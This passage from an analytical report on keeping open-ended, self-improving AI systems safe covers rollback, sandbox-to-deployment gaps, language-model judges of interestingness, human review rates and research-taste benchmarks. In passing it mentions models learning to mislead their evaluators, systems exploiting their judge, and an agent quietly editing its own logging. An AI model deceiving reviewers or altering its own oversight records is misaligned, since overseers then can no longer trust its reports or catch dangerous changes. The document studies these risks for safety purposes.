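Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent were rarer still. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which always enforced the withdrawal of a record. Two returned the withdrawn record together with its replacement and ranked the withdrawn one first, though one did so only after the testers overrode its default filter.

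Chen and colleagues describe one partial success. A system called SafeEvolve tracks the harm associated with each saved skill and retires the skill when that harm crosses a threshold. In its tests, agents did not retrieve retired skills, but the tests did not cover everything the agents had already derived from those skills. An operator can repair only the derived material it has found, so Chen and colleagues want every repair report to state which places the operator checked and which it could not reach.

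Deployed versions are hard to recall, which is a strong reason to keep new ones in the sandbox longer. If an agent deletes the wrong records in the sandbox, the operator can discard the environment and start again from a copy. After deployment, the same mistake may affect customers before anyone notices, and removing the agent does not restore their records.

### Versions that are too dangerous to try

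The system normally has to run a version before the archive can show that it is dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find desirable artifacts without ever trying a catastrophic one, a problem they call selective discovery. Their simplest proposed benchmark uses novelty search, which looks for behaviors unlike any seen so far. The search would have to find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

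In a harder version, the search would have to find excellent examples in a list of wanted categories without finding a good example in any category on a forbidden list. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that similarities in meaning between categories might help the search avoid the forbidden ones. For example, a search for database tools might explore programs that make backups and avoid programs that delete records. But a program that removes old backups is similar to both kinds, and a search that avoided it might miss something useful.

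They proposed these benchmarks without results, and also asked what it would take to reach a given level of confidence. The search must evaluate an artifact before trying it, which is least reliable for the unfamiliar artifacts that an open-ended system is supposed to produce. A solution would be most valuable where a sandbox gives little protection. For example, an operator can delete a destructive script before it reaches a real server, but a design for a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person reads the archive.

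### From the sandbox to the world

A version can also pass every test in the sandbox and fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when people move agents from a simulation into the real world. A simulation inevitably leaves things out, and an agent may depend on something that is true only in the simulation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that results carry over imperfectly, even between two sets of programming tasks. One run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Its best agent scored 30.7% on the full set, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. On SWE-bench, that best agent scored 24.5%, only slightly above the first agent's 20%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run carried over better, scoring 28.9% on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues compared skill in this way but did not run a similar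 comparison for safe behavior.

Isolating an agent makes sandbox tests less informative about how it will behave after deployment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had limited network access, so the experiments provide little evidence about what they would do with full internet access. An operator can make the sandbox more realistic by adding network access, real data and other users, but each addition gives a faulty agent another way to do harm. No sandbox isolates code perfectly, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* software comes with a warning that the model-written code it runs may behave destructively.

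Studying the gap between simulation and the real world directly is laborious. For POET, a system that invents obstacle courses along with agents to cross them, researchers would need a physical robot and would have to build each course by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues propose using two simulators instead. Agents would learn in a simple one, then move to a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics program. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that this method, though much faster than using robots, would not fully represent a move to the real world.

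The operator of the coding agent could do something similar with two copies of the database. The agent would learn on a small copy with invented records and then, before promotion, work on a full-sized copy with simulated users, slow connections and occasional breakdowns. If a routine worked on the small copy but damaged records on the large one, the operator would know that success on the small copy was a poor guide and could find out why. A routine that worked on both could still fail on the live server if both copies left out the same thing, such as a backup program that locks the records for an hour every night.

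## Does it help if people review what the system finds interesting?

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their scores on a fixed test. A system that invents its own tasks has no such test, so in several recent systems a language model chooses what to try next by predicting what people would find interesting. People can review what the system produces, what the model selects, or the model itself. Such review can keep the search productive and show where it is heading, but it is a poor way to find dangerous artifacts, because a dangerous artifact may look dull.

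### How OMNI decides what to practice

An agent learns little from a task it always completes or always fails, so designers often have it practice tasks on which its success rate is changing. This change is called learning progress. But an agent can keep making progress forever on tasks that nobody cares about. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly arranges silverware in slightly new ways. Researchers had tried to rule out such tasks with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents found trivial ways to score well on those formulas.

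OMNI replaces the formula with a model of interestingness. This is a language model that predicts which tasks people would find worth learning, based on what it learned in training about what interests people.

For each task, OMNI keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one recent and one that lags behind it. It adjusts both so that changes count for more when success is still rare, and gives the task the weight

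*w* = |*f*(*p*_recent) − *f*(*p*_gradual)| × *b*

Here *f* is the adjustment, and *b* is 1 if the language model labels the task interesting and 0.001 if it labels the task boring. The agent's chance of practicing a task is the task's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Because the formula does not depend on the direction of the change, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

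The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They chose 15 tasks that they considered interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or more pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. If the agent showed the same learning progress on all of the 105 tasks it could complete, it would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones without a judge, and 99.4% with a judge that labeled every task correctly.

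An agent trained with OMNI typically learned 82 of the tasks, compared with 55 for learning progress alone and 4 for random practice. It learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 and 3. In a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 also invented the tasks, the agent learned 13, compared with 2 and none. The kitchen results are harder to interpret because the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. GPT-4 may have helped as much by proposing feasible tasks as by proposing interesting ones.

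The Crafter result also provides little evidence about human taste in general, since the researchers themselves decided which tasks were interesting. GPT-3 did almost as well as an ideal judge they built for comparison, so it evidently treated collecting five pieces of wood as similar to collecting four. Judging which scientific discovery to pursue is much harder.

The agent can still practice a task that the judge marks as boring. If a dangerous task would normally take up 1% of the agent's practice and the judge marked it as boring, the agent would still try it at least about 10 times in a million attempts. To use this mechanism for safety, an operator would have to set the weight for tasks marked as boring to zero.

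### Writing new worlds in code

OMNI still needed people to supply the simulated world. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the world too. The system keeps an archive of the tasks its simulated robots have solved or failed. It picks one task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and prompts a language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. A model then turns the task description into Python code for the world, the rewards and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five tries to fix it.

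A second judge compares the new task with the most similar ones in the whole archive and discards it if it adds too little. If the judge keeps the task, a robot trains on it, starting from what an earlier robot learned on the most similar solved task. A model writes both the world and a separate program that checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the robot fails, the system revises the task, and after a set number of failed attempts it archives the task as a failure.

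In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. The robots in this run solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected only one. When Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the judges, the system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks. They also had a language model count how many of the solved tasks were interesting, and this number kept rising for as long as their budget allowed them to run the system. However, using a language model for this count meant that OMNI-EPIC was partly measured by the standard it was built to satisfy.

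Faldor and colleagues asked 50 participants whether robots had completed their tasks, and the answers matched the system's automatic success check 72.7% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether people would have found the tasks interesting. But if the participants were right, more than a quarter of the automatic verdicts were wrong, which matters because the system builds new tasks on those it has recorded as solved.

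*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's and language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. Of the models tested, the small Mistral 7B matched people's ratings best, and OpenAI's o3, which is much better at mathematics, matched them worst. But when Mistral, o3 and a third model wrote 30 problems each, the researchers had to discard 12 of Mistral's as invalid, for example because a problem had no correct answer, and none of the other models'. A model can apparently match people's ratings without understanding the problems well, so agreement with those ratings is not enough to make it a good judge.

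### When people do the selecting

People have also steered open-ended searches themselves. On Picbreeder, a website from 2007, visitors picked the images they liked from a screen of abstract ones, and the site then showed them variations on their choices. They could publish an image for others to breed from. Over time the images came to resemble butterflies, skulls and cars, although nobody had set the software that goal. Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, bred a car from another visitor's picture of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Sheth and colleagues cite Picbreeder as evidence that human feedback can steer an open-ended search, and as an example of how hard the results of such a search are to reproduce.

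In 2014, Brian Woolley and Stanley combined human choice with novelty search, which keeps whatever behaves most differently from anything seen before. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that human input made the search more efficient. It was still an open question then whether human input could also make the products safer.

Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that human selection can be too expensive to use at scale, so they suggest training a model on people's preferences and letting it guide the search. OMNI's judge does a similar job, but it learned from general text, not from people's verdicts on its choices.

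Animal breeding offers evidence that selection can make a product safer. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They contrast it with the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders selected for tameness itself and controlled which animals bred, whereas nobody could select among the toads after their release. Picbreeder's visitors had the same kind of control as the fox breeders, but they selected for beauty or fun.

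### What reviewers can look at

Suppose the coding agent invents its own database tools in a sandbox, and a language model judges which ones are worth developing further. Reviewers who read the tools themselves can find concrete faults, such as a password in a script, and block a tool before the agent builds on it. But they can check only the tools they have time to read, and reading one tool won't show what it can do in combination with others. Tools also get harder to review as they get more complicated. Sheth and colleagues note that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, which would make a bad tool look good.

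Reviewers could instead read short descriptions of what the judge selected and rejected. They might notice, for example, that the share of selected tools that delete records rose from 2% to 15% in a month, even though each tool looked reasonable by itself. They could then use the lineage records described earlier to find which choices began the trend. Reviewers also need to check the rejected tools, because the judge may reject a dangerous tool as uninteresting, and the agent may already have saved it.

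Reviewers can test the judge without any artifacts from the system. They could write 50 pairs of tools that differ only in whether the tool asks for confirmation before changing data. If the judge preferred the version without confirmation in 40 of the 50 pairs, it would be steering the search toward tools that change data without asking, and correcting it would improve later choices. Reviewers would still need to read the tools already in the archive, because the test doesn't examine them.

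A judge also needs repeated testing because the system may learn to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimizes against it. If developers trained a task generator on the judge's approval, that approval might no longer indicate that a task was interesting. Zhang and colleagues propose collecting new human ratings as often as necessary and retraining the judge on them. Sheth and colleagues worry that people's preferences may also adapt to what machines produce, in which case reviewers who had read the agent's tools every day for a year would be a poor standard for the judge. An operator could check for this by occasionally collecting ratings from people who have never seen the system's output.

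### Interesting artifacts and dangerous ones

An artifact can be new, interesting or dangerous in any combination. A clever chess problem is new and interesting but harmless. A new method of escaping from a sandbox is all three. The coding agent's most dangerous change was to add an option to an existing script and save a password in it, which was neither especially new nor interesting. A judge that ranked the agent's work by interest would probably have put that script near the bottom.

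Suppose a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day, of which 20 are dangerous, and reviewers read the 100 that the judge ranks as most interesting. If interest and danger are unrelated, each dangerous artifact has a 1% chance of being read, so reviewers see one every five days on average. If dangerous artifacts are ten times as likely as harmless ones to rank that high, reviewers see about two a day and miss the other 18. The table compares these cases with other ways of choosing 100 artifacts.

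| How reviewers choose 100 artifacts a day | Dangerous artifacts they see each day |
|---|---|
| Most interesting, if danger is unrelated to interest | 0.2 |
| Most interesting, if dangerous ones are ten times as likely to rank high | About 2 |
| Most interesting, if dangerous ones are a tenth as likely to rank high | 0.02 |
| At random | 0.2 |
| Flagged by a filter that catches 15 of the 20 | 15 |

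A random audit finds no more dangerous artifacts than a ranking unrelated to danger, but it lets reviewers estimate how many the system produces. In 30 days, reviewers would read 3,000 random artifacts and find about six dangerous ones. They could estimate that 0.2% of all artifacts were dangerous, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. If they found six among the most interesting artifacts, they couldn't estimate the total, because the system might be producing 20 dangerous artifacts a day that are no more likely than the rest to rank high, or only two a day that are ten times as likely to.

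The danger filter in the table finds 75 times as many dangerous artifacts as the random audit for the same amount of reading, even though 85 of the 100 artifacts it flags are harmless. Like the layered monitors described earlier, it looks for danger directly. However, the five dangerous artifacts it misses may be of an unfamiliar kind, which an open-ended system is especially likely to produce. Randomly checking 100 a day from the 9,900 artifacts the filter passes would find one of these only about every 20 days.

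All these figures hold only if reviewers recognize every dangerous artifact they read. If they recognize only half, every number in the table falls by half. They can easily miss a change that looks like tidying, as agent 114's edit to its own logging did.

Whether review happens before or after the system builds on an artifact also matters. If reviewers only sample the archive, nearly all of the 20 dangerous artifacts can become the starting point for others that same day. Suppose instead that a person must approve each artifact before it enters the archive, and that reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous artifacts they read. If the ranking is unrelated to danger, one dangerous artifact would enter the archive about every 50 days, a thousandfold reduction. But most of that reduction, a factor of 100, comes from admitting only 1% of the output, while the reviewers' skill contributes the remaining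 factor of ten.

### How well models judge research

In open-ended systems meant to do research, the judge has to choose among research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can do this in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which researchers felt strongly confident.

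Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest on general tests of agents, so general ability does not guarantee good judgment of research.

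Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. If those 74 are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the weakness could matter because OMNI-EPIC's second judge also compares each new task with the most similar tasks in the archive.

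People's judgments were not very consistent either. Estimated agreement among researchers was only 53% before discussion, and reached 68% afterward for the preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were substantive, but others arose because one person had misread a proposal. An operator who relies on a single reviewer's first impression can therefore expect a noisy result, and could improve it by having two reviewers talk before they decide.

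Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at choosing what to study than at planning how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of human taste, though they struggled more to turn the right directions into concrete approaches than to find them. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the agents' proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in chance of success. Reviewers of an open-ended system may face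 the same problem, because good presentation can make a weak artifact look better than it is.

The AI proposals that shared no ideas with human papers did worst. The researchers take this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked. Experts may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but if the researchers are right, many of the products that look newest to people will not be worth pursuing.

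These results give operators of research systems a reason to keep people involved in choosing directions. They apply less to systems such as OMNI, where the judge only has to detect when two game tasks are nearly the same. None of the tests measured whether a model can identify dangerous ideas. A model whose judgments of what is interesting matched a scientist's perfectly could still approve a dangerous idea, because the scientist might find it interesting too.

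### Is there a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety?

Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of an open-ended system's speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse, and that this conflict is inherent in open-ended exploration. Speed is the rate at which the system produces artifacts, novelty is how original those artifacts are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

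Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, the agent reportedly had more than 300,000 users, its registry of add-on skills had passed 5,400 entries, and a security audit had found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that a fast-growing registry can contain many vulnerabilities, but not that speed caused them, because there is no comparison with a registry that grew slowly.

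The general claim that safety trades off against speed and novelty is therefore unsupported, and its strong form is false. A program that composes chess problems can become faster and more original without becoming more dangerous. An operator can also make a system safer without slowing it down by replacing a poor danger filter with a better one. At most, the trade-off applies to a system whose operator has already made every improvement that doesn't reduce speed or novelty.

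A narrower version does follow from simple arithmetic when people have to review everything. If reviewers have *R* minutes a day, the system produces *n* artifacts a day, and each takes *m* minutes to review, the largest share they can review is

*R* / (*n* × *m*)

Reviewers with a combined 1,500 minutes a day who spend 15 minutes on each artifact can review all the output of a system that produces 100 artifacts a day. If the system doubles its speed, they can review only half. If instead its artifacts become so unfamiliar that each takes an hour, they can review a quarter. Reviewers could cover more if hiring raised *R* or better tools for understanding artifacts reduced *m*. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much artifacts may change from one to the next, which would give up some novelty to keep them reviewable.

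They recommend a different balance for different fields. Art and games can tolerate more exploration with weaker safeguards, whereas drug discovery calls for slower exploration and less novelty. This advice is sound even without the general claim, because it depends only on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Does review destroy creativity?

Sheth and colleagues describe a skeptical view that safety measures for open-ended systems may be either ineffective or so restrictive that they remove the systems' benefits. They respond that they want early analysis of risks, not broad limits on development. Their response leaves open how many artifacts a reviewer should reject.

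Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary societies that each want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so progress is fast but dangerous discoveries spread too. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share with one another, which would probably slow progress badly. They use the comparison to show that the best arrangement is unclear, and they offer no evidence about where the balance lies.

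Past work supports the objection that human review can discard useful intermediate steps. Novelty search and the Darwin Gödel Machine both benefited from keeping intermediate forms that scored badly, which a reviewer who approved only improvements would have discarded. On Picbreeder, a committee looking for cars would have had no reason to keep the alien face that later evolved into one.

Even occasional mistakes by reviewers could add up over a long line of descent. Suppose a discovery depends on 50 steps in a row, and reviewers have a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance that all 50 are approved is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of steps, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A real search would lose less than this because it can often reach the same discovery by another route.

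These examples are evidence that rejecting artifacts for looking unpromising does damage, but they don't show that rejecting dangerous ones does similar damage. Picbreeder was creative even though people made every selection, because each visitor followed their own taste and nobody needed approval. OMNI's agent learned more tasks when a judge steered it away from most of the available tasks. An operator could therefore tell reviewers to block only dangerous artifacts and leave dull or puzzling ones alone. The strictest review could wait until promotion, when an artifact is about to leave the sandbox.

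How much the review reduces creativity would then depend on how often reviewers mistake a harmless artifact for a dangerous one, and on how easily the search finds another route. Researchers could measure this with little effort in a system such as OMNI-EPIC by deleting 1% of new tasks at random in some runs and 10% in others, then counting how many different tasks the robots still learn to solve.
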